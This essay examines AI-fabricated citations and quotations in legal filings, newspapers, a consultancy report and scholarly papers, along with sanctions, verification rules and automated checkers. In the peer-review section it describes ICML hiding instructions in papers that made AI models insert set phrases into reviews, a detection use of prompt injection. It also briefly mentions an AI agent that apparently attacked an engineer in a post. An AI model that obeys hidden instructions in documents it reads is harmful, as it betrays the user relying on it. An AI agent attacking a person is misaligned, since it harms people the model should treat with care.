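Many of the people who file invented cases represent themselves, so they have no professional licence at risk. In October 2025, Charlotin's database held 160 American cases in which people represented themselves and 114 in which lawyers or paralegals were responsible. People without a lawyer can still lose the case or pay a fine. They may not know that AI invents cases, and often can't afford the databases that lawyers use to check.

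A warning doesn't always stop someone from filing fake citations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, describes a defendant in Michigan whom a judge told in August 2025 to verify his citations. By November he had submitted dozens more fake or misrepresented cases, which he blamed on editing errors and stylistic mistakes. The judge imposed a monetary sanction.

AI may also encourage people to file weak claims. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that self-represented people's complaints with signs of AI use cited more law than others but were associated with higher dismissal rates. A complaint full of citations might look strong to the person who filed it, even if the case is weak.

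Recorded cases involving American lawyers also increased. The database listed 114 in early October 2025 and 239 when Elrod consulted it in February 2026, although some of the additions may have been older decisions. Existing penalties haven't eliminated the problem among lawyers, but nobody knows how many more invented cases lawyers would have cited without them.

### Data that would settle it

Researchers would need to know how often errors occur in filings that nobody has complained about. Each year, they could check every citation in random samples of lawyers' briefs from several courts. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case, they would need about 4,700 briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. A sample of this size is feasible because computers can do the first check of the citations.

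To isolate the effect of penalties, researchers could compare courts before and after one of them imposes a heavy, well-publicised fine. If briefs improved in that court but not in the others, the fine would be a plausible cause. Researchers could also make use of the random assignment of cases to judges in many American courts. Some judges fine lawyers for citing an invented case and others only warn them, so researchers could check whether the fined lawyers make fewer new errors in later briefs than the warned ones.

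Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) notes Oliver Roberts's proposal to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give a more complete count of penalties and show whether they differ between courts. It would not count errors that courts miss, so the random samples would still be necessary.

### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, looked up the lawyers behind the 114 American cases for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and counted 129 law firms and government offices. Half of these were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, about half of which involved ChatGPT.

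This doesn't prove that lawyers in small firms are more careless. Solo and small practices make up much of the American legal profession, and the analysis doesn't compare their share of these cases with their share of all filings. Large firms may use AI less for briefs, or catch more errors before filing because they have more people and better databases.

Lack of time is a likely cause, though. Pfefferkorn describes lawyers with heavy caseloads, little support, and health or family problems. A lawyer before the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware admitted to using language models to ease the workload at a small firm. A larger fine makes an error more expensive for such lawyers but doesn't give them more time to find it.

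Five lawyers appeared in more than one case in Pfefferkorn's sample, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. A lawyer may have filed several faulty briefs before a court reacted to the first, so repeat cases don't necessarily show that penalties fail.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps the *UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. On a provisional classification, 64% of entries involved people representing themselves, 18% involved lawyers or their firms, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee stresses that the entries include suspected and disputed errors, that one judgment may account for more than one entry, and that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. They also don't show that British lawyers are more careful than American ones.

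Senior lawyers can also fail to check AI output. A *Guardian* report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, described a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The case reportedly came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Someone using a search engine may not think of the result as AI output that needs checking.

### What the fines are worth

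Most of the fines in the table come from *Gardner v. Combs* (2025), a court order that reviewed earlier penalties, and from the individual cases this section describes. Mealey's reported the Ohio case in *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To 'Most Egregious' Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026). The fines in the table are examples and not a representative sample.

| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *Ramirez v. Humala*, 2025 | $1,000 |
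| *Dehghani v. Castro*, 2025 | $1,500 and compulsory training |
| *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, 2026 | $1,500 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *HoosierVac*, 2025 | $6,000, reduced from a recommended $15,000 |
| Two lawyers in Ohio, 2026 | $7,500, contempt of court and referral for discipline |

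Courts also use other penalties. Charlotin's database includes a Florida case in which lawyers had to pay $7,000 in costs and talk to bar associations or law students about the experience. In many other cases, the court only issued a warning.

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and a brief cites 20 cases. Checking that each case exists takes one minute, so checking all 20 costs $100. Reading the relevant passage of each takes five minutes, or $500 in total. If one brief in ten contains an invented case and the existence checks would always find it, those checks are worth the cost when an undetected invented case would cost the lawyer more than $1,000. If one brief in ten misdescribes a real case, reading the passages is worth the cost only when that error would cost more than $5,000.

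With these hypothetical figures, a $2,500 fine makes looking up cases worthwhile for a lawyer who expects courts to catch at least 40% of invented ones. It doesn't make reading them worthwhile, even if courts catch every misdescribed case. Fines of this size could therefore contribute to the change Elrod noticed, from invented cases to false descriptions of real ones. Better AI tools could have the same effect.

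But a lawyer can lose more than the fine. A public order can drive away clients and a referral can threaten the lawyer's licence, which may well matter more than the money. As with crime, the chance of being caught may also matter more than the size of the penalty.

### A correction that kept the errors

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants pointed out in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day, the lawyer who signed the brief admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise it and had not checked the citations before filing. He filed a corrected version, but the judge, Will (2026), found that the lawyer had removed the quotation marks from the false statements and left the statements in.

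After a complaint that words quoted from a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, were not in it, the corrected brief removed the quotation marks. It still cited the decision for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests almost always align with those of the organisations they serve. The decision concerned someone's use of company money for personal benefit, and anyone who opened it could have seen that it doesn't contain that idea.

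The lawyer knew about the risks of AI, having chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and led its internal training, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He had given the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and did not verify the authorities himself before filing. In November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She did not order him to take an AI ethics course, because he had already taken several.

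Under the court's version of Rule 11, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Brinsa reports that this firm avoided responsibility because it had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. This gives firms a reason to write policies and train people, which may prevent some errors. But a firm can also reduce its own risk of a penalty by proving that it had a policy, even when its expert on the subject didn't follow it.

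The plaintiffs won the fee dispute anyway. Clients may therefore have little reason to complain about a flawed brief. If the other side hadn't checked the citations, the lawyer might have faced no consequences.

### More errors and worse excuses

Some corrections introduced new errors. In *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, Masnick (2026) describes how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) recounts a California case in which a revised brief still contained false citations, and the judge struck the briefs from the record.

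These lawyers already knew that a court was watching them, so the chance of being caught must have been far higher than for an ordinary brief. If they had simply weighed that risk against the time needed to check the citations, the second brief should have been much better than the first. They may have been in a hurry or used the same tool again. They may also have corrected the citations the court had named and assumed the rest were sound.

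Opponents can't always be relied on to catch each other's errors. In a Mississippi case, both sides filed fabrications. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed false citations in a motion and began drafting an order about them, then waited to see whether the other side would use false citations too. The other side did not, but it flagged only one non-existent quotation.

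Fear of a penalty can also lead people to hide what happened. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, Elrod's court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly, and said she had used it to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her and fined her $2,500 for the unchecked brief and for not being forthcoming.

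Brinsa reports that a federal prosecutor blamed fabricated quotations on filing a draft by mistake and did not tell the court that they came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour.

Courts can encourage people to admit their mistakes by penalizing them less when they do. In the *HoosierVac* case, the judge reduced the recommended fine from $15,000 to $6,000 because the lawyer had since tried to learn and follow professional standards. If the reduction is too large, though, lawyers may expect to avoid punishment by apologizing.

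### Who has to read the cases

Judges have mostly refused to let whoever signs a brief pass responsibility to someone else. In *Leiske*, Judge Will held that a lawyer can't meet the duty of reasonable inquiry by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, according to Reason, a lawyer used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He said he had asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. A California appeals court decided that having the paralegal verify the quotations would have been inappropriate even if she had understood the request, because State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output before filing.

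A paralegal can confirm that a quotation appears on the right page, but judging whether the case supports the argument takes legal knowledge. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio* also had reason to be suspicious, because the AI tool gave him exactly the quotations he needed when his own earlier research on the issue had found nothing like them. The paralegal may not have known that. The lawyer waited more than three months to identify and withdraw the errors, and the court fined him $1,500.

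The same rule doesn't protect junior staff from other consequences. In the Pennsylvania case, the attorney who signed the filing answered to the court and admitted she was wrong to rely on others' work, but she also fired her firm's junior attorney.

It is less clear what should happen to lawyers who sign at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware federal case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules with a brief that cited invented authorities. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third was local counsel, a lawyer admitted in that court who works alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, and the judge did not fine him.

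Sparing the local counsel rewards his honesty, and he had little chance to check the work. But he could have demanded more time or refused to sign. If courts regularly excuse late review, lawyers have less reason to insist on seeing a brief earlier. Other judges seem less forgiving. Currier (2026) quotes a June *ABA Journal* report that more courts were "coming down" on lawyers who had not made the mistakes themselves.

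### Certificates

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented people to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI text for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments called the rule unnecessary because existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court dropped it. Two years later Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse, but there is no way to know whether the certificate would have prevented that.

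Other jurisdictions have proposed or adopted verification rules. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A Texas proposal would require anyone who signs a filing to confirm that its citations, quotations and descriptions of decisions are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a state rule requiring verification in filings that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

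These rules add little to a lawyer's formal duty, but their wording and timing might still help. In the film-question experiments, penalties seemed to work better when the rule appeared beside every question. A certificate on the last page is a similar reminder, although a lawyer who signs one every week may soon stop reading it.

People can also sign a certificate that isn't true. In *An v. Archblock*, summarised by the law firm Morris James (2025), a self-represented man admitted using AI but wrongly insisted that he had confirmed all his citations. Some orders require more detail. In one case listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a magistrate judge told a plaintiff to name the AI tool in a sworn declaration, highlight the passages it had written, and confirm that they were accurate. The judge can then see which passages to check, but the plaintiff is still the one confirming their accuracy.

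Shay Elbaum's proposal, which Lawyer Ex Machina also noted, would require people to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. They would have to look for each case, and would probably notice if one didn't exist. The court would still have to compare a few copies with an official source, because the lawyers in *Mata* filed invented ones.

### What automatic checkers catch

Software can look up every citation in a brief within minutes, so courts or lawyers could use it to check every filing for invented cases. But a simple lookup would not flag *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, because the case is real.

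An AI model can also compare the cited page with the argument. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested 14 model configurations on real citations, some altered to point to an unrelated case or to the wrong page of the right case. The models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 52–83% of the wrong pages in legal briefs and 37–61% in court opinions. When they missed a wrong page, they tended to accept it because it covered a similar topic.

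The models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, one of them to the wrong page. On Verma's figures for briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have an 83% chance of catching the error and would wrongly flag three or four of the other citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 54% chance of catching it and would wrongly flag only one or two. A busy lawyer might still prefer Claude Opus 4.6 because it leaves fewer false alarms to check.

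Liu and colleagues gave their checkers access to legal databases and several kinds of planted error. The most thorough checker, based on GPT-5, found 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misdescribed decisions and 53% of wrong page references. Software can therefore detect misdescribed decisions. But only about 41% of this checker's flags were correct, even though half the excerpts contained a planted error. In ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer, an even larger share of the flags would be false alarms. A second checker, based on Claude Opus 4.8, found only 63% of the errors, but about 76% of its flags were correct.

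Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database the checkers used. It had no record of 132 genuine citations, and one of the weaker models flagged two-thirds of them as fabricated. Page numbers were often available only from commercial services. People representing themselves would therefore get worse results from the same checker than lawyers with subscriptions, unless courts made complete records freely available, as Canada largely does.

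The output of paid legal research tools also needs checking. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial AI research tools, some marketed as free of hallucinations, gave false information on 17–33% of queries. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings by someone who had taken legal propositions from one such tool without confirming them.

If lawyers rely on lookups alone, they may cite fewer invented cases but misdescribe real ones just as often. A clean report might make them less likely to open the cases. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring lawyers to quote the sentence in each main authority that supports their argument and give its page number. Software could then confirm that the sentence is there, and the judge could quickly see whether it supports the argument. Deleting quotation marks, as the lawyer in *Leiske* did, would not meet this requirement.

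## Errors that passed named editors, consultants and researchers

Journalists, consultants and researchers also put their own or their employers' names on AI-assisted work, but courts usually can't fine them for a careless check. A reporter might lose a job over an error, and a consultancy might lose part of its fee. If no reader notices the error, they might face no penalty.

### A reading list that nobody looked up

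On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a 64-page summer guide. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that a freelance writer generated the guide's list of recommended books with an AI app and did not check it. More than half of the books did not exist, according to Fortune (2025). *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried the same guide.

The writer worked for King Features, a content distributor owned by the publisher Hearst, which sold the guide to newspapers. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025) quotes him as saying that he always checked AI material but had failed to this time. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, reviewed the guide either. In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a vice president said the company had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features because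 it assumed a newspaper publisher would have edited them. Apparently nobody at the distributor or the newspaper looked up the titles on the writer's list, although checking each one would have taken about a minute.

A book podcaster was the first to notice the errors in an AI-generated summer reading list published in the *Sun-Times*. King Features fired the writer, who told NPR, in *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, that the mistake had nothing to do with the *Sun-Times*. But the list had no byline, so most readers saw only the newspaper's name. The newspaper's chief executive later wrote that it had become "the poster child" of what could go wrong with AI.

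Chicago Public Media said it would change its policy to require its own editors to oversee content it buys. This closes the gap, but takes some of the time that buying the guide was meant to save.

### A reporter who knew the risks

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer whom an AI agent had apparently attacked in a post. The article contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said them, and the site took the article down less than two hours after publishing it, according to MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry*. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Ars Technica then dismissed its senior AI reporter over his part in the story.

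According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter said he had been ill and in a hurry and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase for a quotation. He covered AI, and Ars Technica already had a written policy on it. In the site's *Editor’s Note* (2026), the editor-in-chief said that it had been reporting on the risks of relying on AI tools for years. The reporter therefore knew about the risks and, as it turned out, had a lot at stake personally, but he was short of time and energy that day.

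In April, Ars Technica published a version of its *AI policy* (2026) for readers. Under the policy, anyone who uses AI tools is responsible for the accuracy of the work and can't transfer that responsibility to colleagues, editors or the tools. According to the site, these standards applied before the incident. They establish who is to blame, but somebody still has to compare each quotation with its source, and an editor who knows that the reporter will take all the blame has less reason to do so.

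*The New York Times* similarly presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2026). Such an error can be hard to catch by reading alone, because if the summary is accurate, even an expert on Canadian politics may see nothing wrong with it.

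### Caught by the accounts department

Newsrooms sometimes discover these errors themselves. The *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit outlet, published an AI-written column by a fake author. According to Tobitt, the outlet suspected nothing until the author sent an invoice under a different name. *Wired* had caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before. An invoice has to lead to a real person with a bank account, so it can expose a fake author even when the writing is fluent.

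*What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, became suspicious of a freelancer at the pitch stage and then discovered that major newsrooms had published the freelancer's fake stories. Some editors at those newsrooms may have been just as conscientious, but asking a new writer for notes or a source's phone number takes time, and most new writers are genuine.

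### Four thousand edits and 26 bad quotations

Book publishing is slower than news, so time pressure is a weaker excuse. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe, went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Its editors and proofreaders questioned some of the citations. Rosenbaum (2026) admits in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that the published book still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up. A *New York Times* reporter contacted him about one of them five days after publication, and two days later the story was on the paper's front page.

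Rosenbaum says that he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He and his editors caught obvious errors, such as broken links, but missed errors that read well. The number of edits did not show how much anyone had verified. Similarly, doctors who edited AI-drafted messages often left the medical error in.

He also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during the 15 months of editing. If so, an editor could have checked a quotation early on, found it correct, and then approved the book after AI had introduced an error into it. Checking quotations is safest after the last AI edit.

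Organisers cancelled events, and a podcast dropped a recorded interview. Rosenbaum accepts responsibility and has prepared a corrected edition. For that edition, he sent the journalist Kara Swisher one text message to confirm what she had actually said.

### The consultancy's refund

In October 2025 it emerged that the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte had cited papers and court rulings that don't exist in a report for the Australian government. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, had noticed the false references and alerted the press. According to *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* (정, 2026), a South Korean article on legal responsibility for AI errors, Deloitte submitted a corrected version with 14 of the 141 references removed and refunded part of its fee.

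Deloitte should have checked the references before delivering the report, and the government could have checked them before accepting it. Either could have checked a random sample of 20 instead of all 141. If the 14 references that Deloitte removed were all false, the sample would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes per reference, the check would have taken less than two hours.

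The firm refunded some of the government's money, but the government still had to doubt the research it had received. No penalty for an individual seems to have become public, so the people who wrote and approved the report may have lost a bonus or nothing.

정 warns that approving content without reviewing it can worsen a company's legal position. A manager who only presses a button leaves a record of a review that never took place, which makes the failure to review more obvious. In a dispute, the company needs documents showing who compared what with which source. 정 recommends checking everything in documents that go to outsiders, but only samples of material for internal use.

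### How often references are invented

Newsroom and consultancy cases come to light one at a time, but researchers can estimate how common the errors are in academic work. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. Because some genuine references never match, owing to typing errors or obscure sources, they used the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess over that baseline.

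The table shows their estimates for August 2025. The first three collections hold preprints, which researchers post online before peer review.

| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Social sciences and law | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical research | 0.27% |

Papers on arXiv have about 30 references on average, so a rate of 0.39% means one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many genuine ones. Invented references were also more common in fields whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing.

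Invented references in conference papers have risen steeply. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). At SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers. One example had a real title but listed entirely wrong authors, so Zhao and colleagues would have missed it because they searched for titles.

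Checks for fabricated references can greatly overcount them. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines 50 survey papers about AI. The first version of the study had reported that 17% of references were fabricated. The new version found 13 out of 9,012, or 0.14%, all in four of the papers.

Even careful studies disagree about the number of fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 in biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated more than 8,000 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* study verified only references with a standard identifier, which may have excluded many invented ones, while Zhao's estimate could include genuine references that have become harder to match. Both studies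 found a large increase, and that finding is more reliable than either total.

### Who let the references through

Authors were meant to be the first to check. Papers by one author or a small team had substantially more invented references than papers by larger teams. If diffusion of responsibility were the main influence, larger teams should have done worse. Perhaps one careful co-author is enough to catch the problem. But larger teams may also have more experienced members or use AI differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how sharing responsibility affects how carefully authors check.

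arXiv moderators screen submissions before they appear, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past them. Nobody designed the screening to check reference lists, so this isn't quite a failure of the moderators. Rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones, so the moderators seem to have noticed other signs of careless work.

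The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references into their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after journal editing, peer review and the authors' own revisions. The most influential journals had the lowest rates, but across the broad middle range, better-known journals were no safer.

### What authors now risk

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an AI model had written. After the ban, arXiv will post their papers only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. According to Nature, such evidence includes invented references and a chatbot's offer to make changes left in the text. The Next Web described the ban as the first formal penalty of its kind by a major preprint platform.

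Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, reasoned that if authors left such evidence in, "we can’t trust anything in the paper" (FlowingData, 2026). He also pointed to the code of conduct, under which each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for everything in it. A moderator has to flag the problem and a section chair has to confirm it, and the authors can appeal.

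A year's ban from arXiv is a heavy penalty for a researcher in a fast-moving field. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Software that looks up every reference would help, but it would miss real sources that authors had misdescribed, as it would in court filings.

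The ban's effect is still unknown because all the counts of invented references above end before it began. Meanwhile, submissions to arXiv keep growing. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv began limiting submissions in October, after they had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

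A cap on papers per author can also weaken accountability. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, suspects that such caps mostly lead teams to take names off papers. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, one person was listed on 42 submissions in 2025, but nobody was first author of more than seven. A team would probably take a minor contributor near the limit off the author list rather than give up the paper, leaving one fewer person accountable for the same text.

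### Reviewers whom readers can't name

Peer reviewers are usually anonymous volunteers, unlike authors, who sign their papers. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes rising workloads and widespread fatigue among reviewers. Zhong writes that a machine-learning reviewer can act with "near-total impunity" short of extreme misconduct. The checking model predicts that such a reviewer will do almost nothing.

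Many reviewers do more than that. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) measured the quality of reviews at several conferences over several years and found no consistent decline, despite all the complaints. Professional pride, or curiosity about the paper, may motivate some of the effort that the formula attributes to penalties.

Because reviewers are often authors too, conferences can penalize irresponsible reviewing by rejecting the reviewer's own papers. In 2025, the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors included highly irresponsible reviewers. Some of these reviewers had abandoned their reviews, and others had submitted very poor ones, including some written by AI. For 2026, ICLR adopted a rule that it would reject a paper if the reviewer its authors nominated was irresponsible. The rule gives authors a reason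 to nominate a reliable colleague and to remind that colleague of the deadline. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (2025) analyzes mathematically how authors can reduce the risk of rejection under this rule.

ICML, another of the largest machine learning conferences, goes further in its *Peer-review Ethics*. Reviewers who neglect their duties or submit low-quality reviews may lose every paper on which they are an author.

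### The hidden phrases

ICML used its powers on a large scale in 2026. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use AI. To check that they complied, the organisers hid text in each paper that human readers would not notice and that instructed AI models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to write both by chance.

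*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by 506 of these reviewers broke the rule. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Those papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, so the rejections also affected their co-authors.

The hidden instructions were public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and reviewers could easily have removed them. The organisers therefore probably caught only the most careless reviewers, who had pasted a paper into a chatbot and copied out the answer. Surprisingly many people did this even though their own papers were at risk, and nobody knows how many others the risk deterred.

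ICML already has data that could hint at whether reviewers are less likely to break a promise not to use AI when their own paper is at risk. Of the 506 reviewers it caught breaking that promise, 398 (79%) had a paper that depended on their conduct as a reviewer. If the share was much higher among all the reviewers who made the promise, then those with a paper at risk broke it less often than the rest. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because people who review only to get their own paper considered may be less committed to begin with.

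The organisers punished a broken promise and said they had not judged the quality of the reviews. The Australian news site Crikey similarly took down a series of articles because a writer had broken its policy by using ChatGPT in editing. Such rules are easier to enforce than rules about quality, but a reviewer can follow them and still write a useless review.

### Has punishing reviewers improved reviews?

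There is no good measurement yet. The study of review quality found slight improvements at the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences in 2025, but they may be too small to matter, and the study did not test what caused them. Zhong doubts that rejecting papers can do much, because the penalty is so harsh that organisers can use it only in extreme and provable cases. A reviewer who writes "needs more experiments" on every paper would not face it.

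Zhong proposes a points system instead. A standard review might earn one point and an emergency review two, and a reviewer could spend five points to skip an assignment or 100 on free registration. This would let conferences reward or penalise ordinary behaviour in small steps. However, reviewers might try to earn points by writing more reviews instead of better ones.

The evidence for helping reviewers is stronger than the evidence for penalising them. At ICLR 2025, organisers ran a randomised trial with more than 20,000 reviews, in which an AI tool sent some reviewers optional suggestions for making vague comments more specific. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, reviewers then revised about a quarter of the reviews, which became clearer and more informative. The trial did not show whether reviewers found more of the papers' errors.

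### Forty-five scientists judge the reviews

AI models have no papers or reputation to lose, which makes them an interesting comparison with human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and three AI models. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

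| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models were correct less often than the top-rated human. They were correct slightly more often than the lowest-rated human, but those differences were not statistically significant. On the combined measure in the last column, all three clearly beat the lowest-rated human, and GPT-5.2 also beat the top-rated one.

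These are percentages of the criticisms each reviewer made, and the models were limited to five per paper. In total, the top-rated humans raised about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards as GPT-5.2 did. An author who wanted every serious problem found would still have done better with the best human reviewer, but authors can't choose that person in advance.

A second AI reviewer would add less than a second human reviewer, because pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs of humans. Using a single AI reviewer alongside people looks more useful, since roughly a quarter of the AI criticisms had not been raised by any human reviewer, and most of those were correct.

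The AAAI conference tried adding one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report a cost of under a dollar per paper. Respondents to a voluntary survey rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. Among reviewers and committee members, 49% thought the AI review had missed points that a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. It would take another experiment to learn whether people read a paper less carefully when an AI review is already attached.

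A reviewer can evidently check work usefully without having anything at stake. The lowest-rated human reviewers also had little at stake, and they were more limited by time and patience than a machine is.

### Found by outsiders

A podcaster found the imaginary books, and Shambaugh found the false quotations attributed to him. A reporter from another publication exposed Rosenbaum's false quotations, and an academic noticed Deloitte's false references. None of them had a duty to check, but most had knowledge that the people responsible lacked or didn't use. Shambaugh, for example, could recognise a false quotation in seconds because he knew what he had said.

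These cases can't show how many errors editors and managers catch compared with outside readers, because an error caught before publication rarely becomes news. Suppose the editors of one newspaper catch 95 of every 100 AI errors and readers notice one of the five that remain. At another newspaper, the editors catch 50 and readers notice one of the other 50. Each newspaper has one publicly known error, found by a reader, although the second published ten times as many errors.

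Outside readers also choose what to read. A book about truth that makes the front page attracts people who would enjoy finding a mistake in it, and a government report attracts critics of the policy. A dull brief on a ferry company has perhaps three readers, who bought it to avoid reading the filing. If Ruth's firm waits for complaints, it will learn least about errors in its most trusted briefs.

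The studies of references avoid much of this problem because the researchers searched whole collections instead of waiting for complaints. A newspaper could do the same on a small scale by picking quotations at random from its published articles and asking the people quoted whether they had said them. It would then find any false quotations in the sample before anyone complained. If all 300 quotations in a sample were genuine, the editor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the newspaper's published quotations were false.

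## What happens when nobody answers for the content

The *Chicago Sun-Times* apologised for listing books that did not exist, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. Their checks had failed, but readers and clients at least knew whom to complain to. Some publishers of AI-generated material have no editor, no real byline and no working contact address. Ruth's firm would become one of these publishers if it sent out 400 unsigned briefs a day.

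### Where the sorting goes

When Ruth has to sign each brief, she corrects or rejects most of the bad drafts before they reach a client. If nobody signs and one draft in ten contains an error, 40 wrong briefs go out every day, and clients have to work out which briefs to trust.

Leaving readers to check the content takes far more time. Ruth checks a brief once, in about 12 minutes. If 50 pension funds receive it and each checks it just as thoroughly, they spend ten hours in total to get the same result. Most won't bother, because each fund weighs the time only against its own possible loss. Those that do check see only the finished page and don't know, as Ruth does, that the drafting model sometimes reads last year's column.

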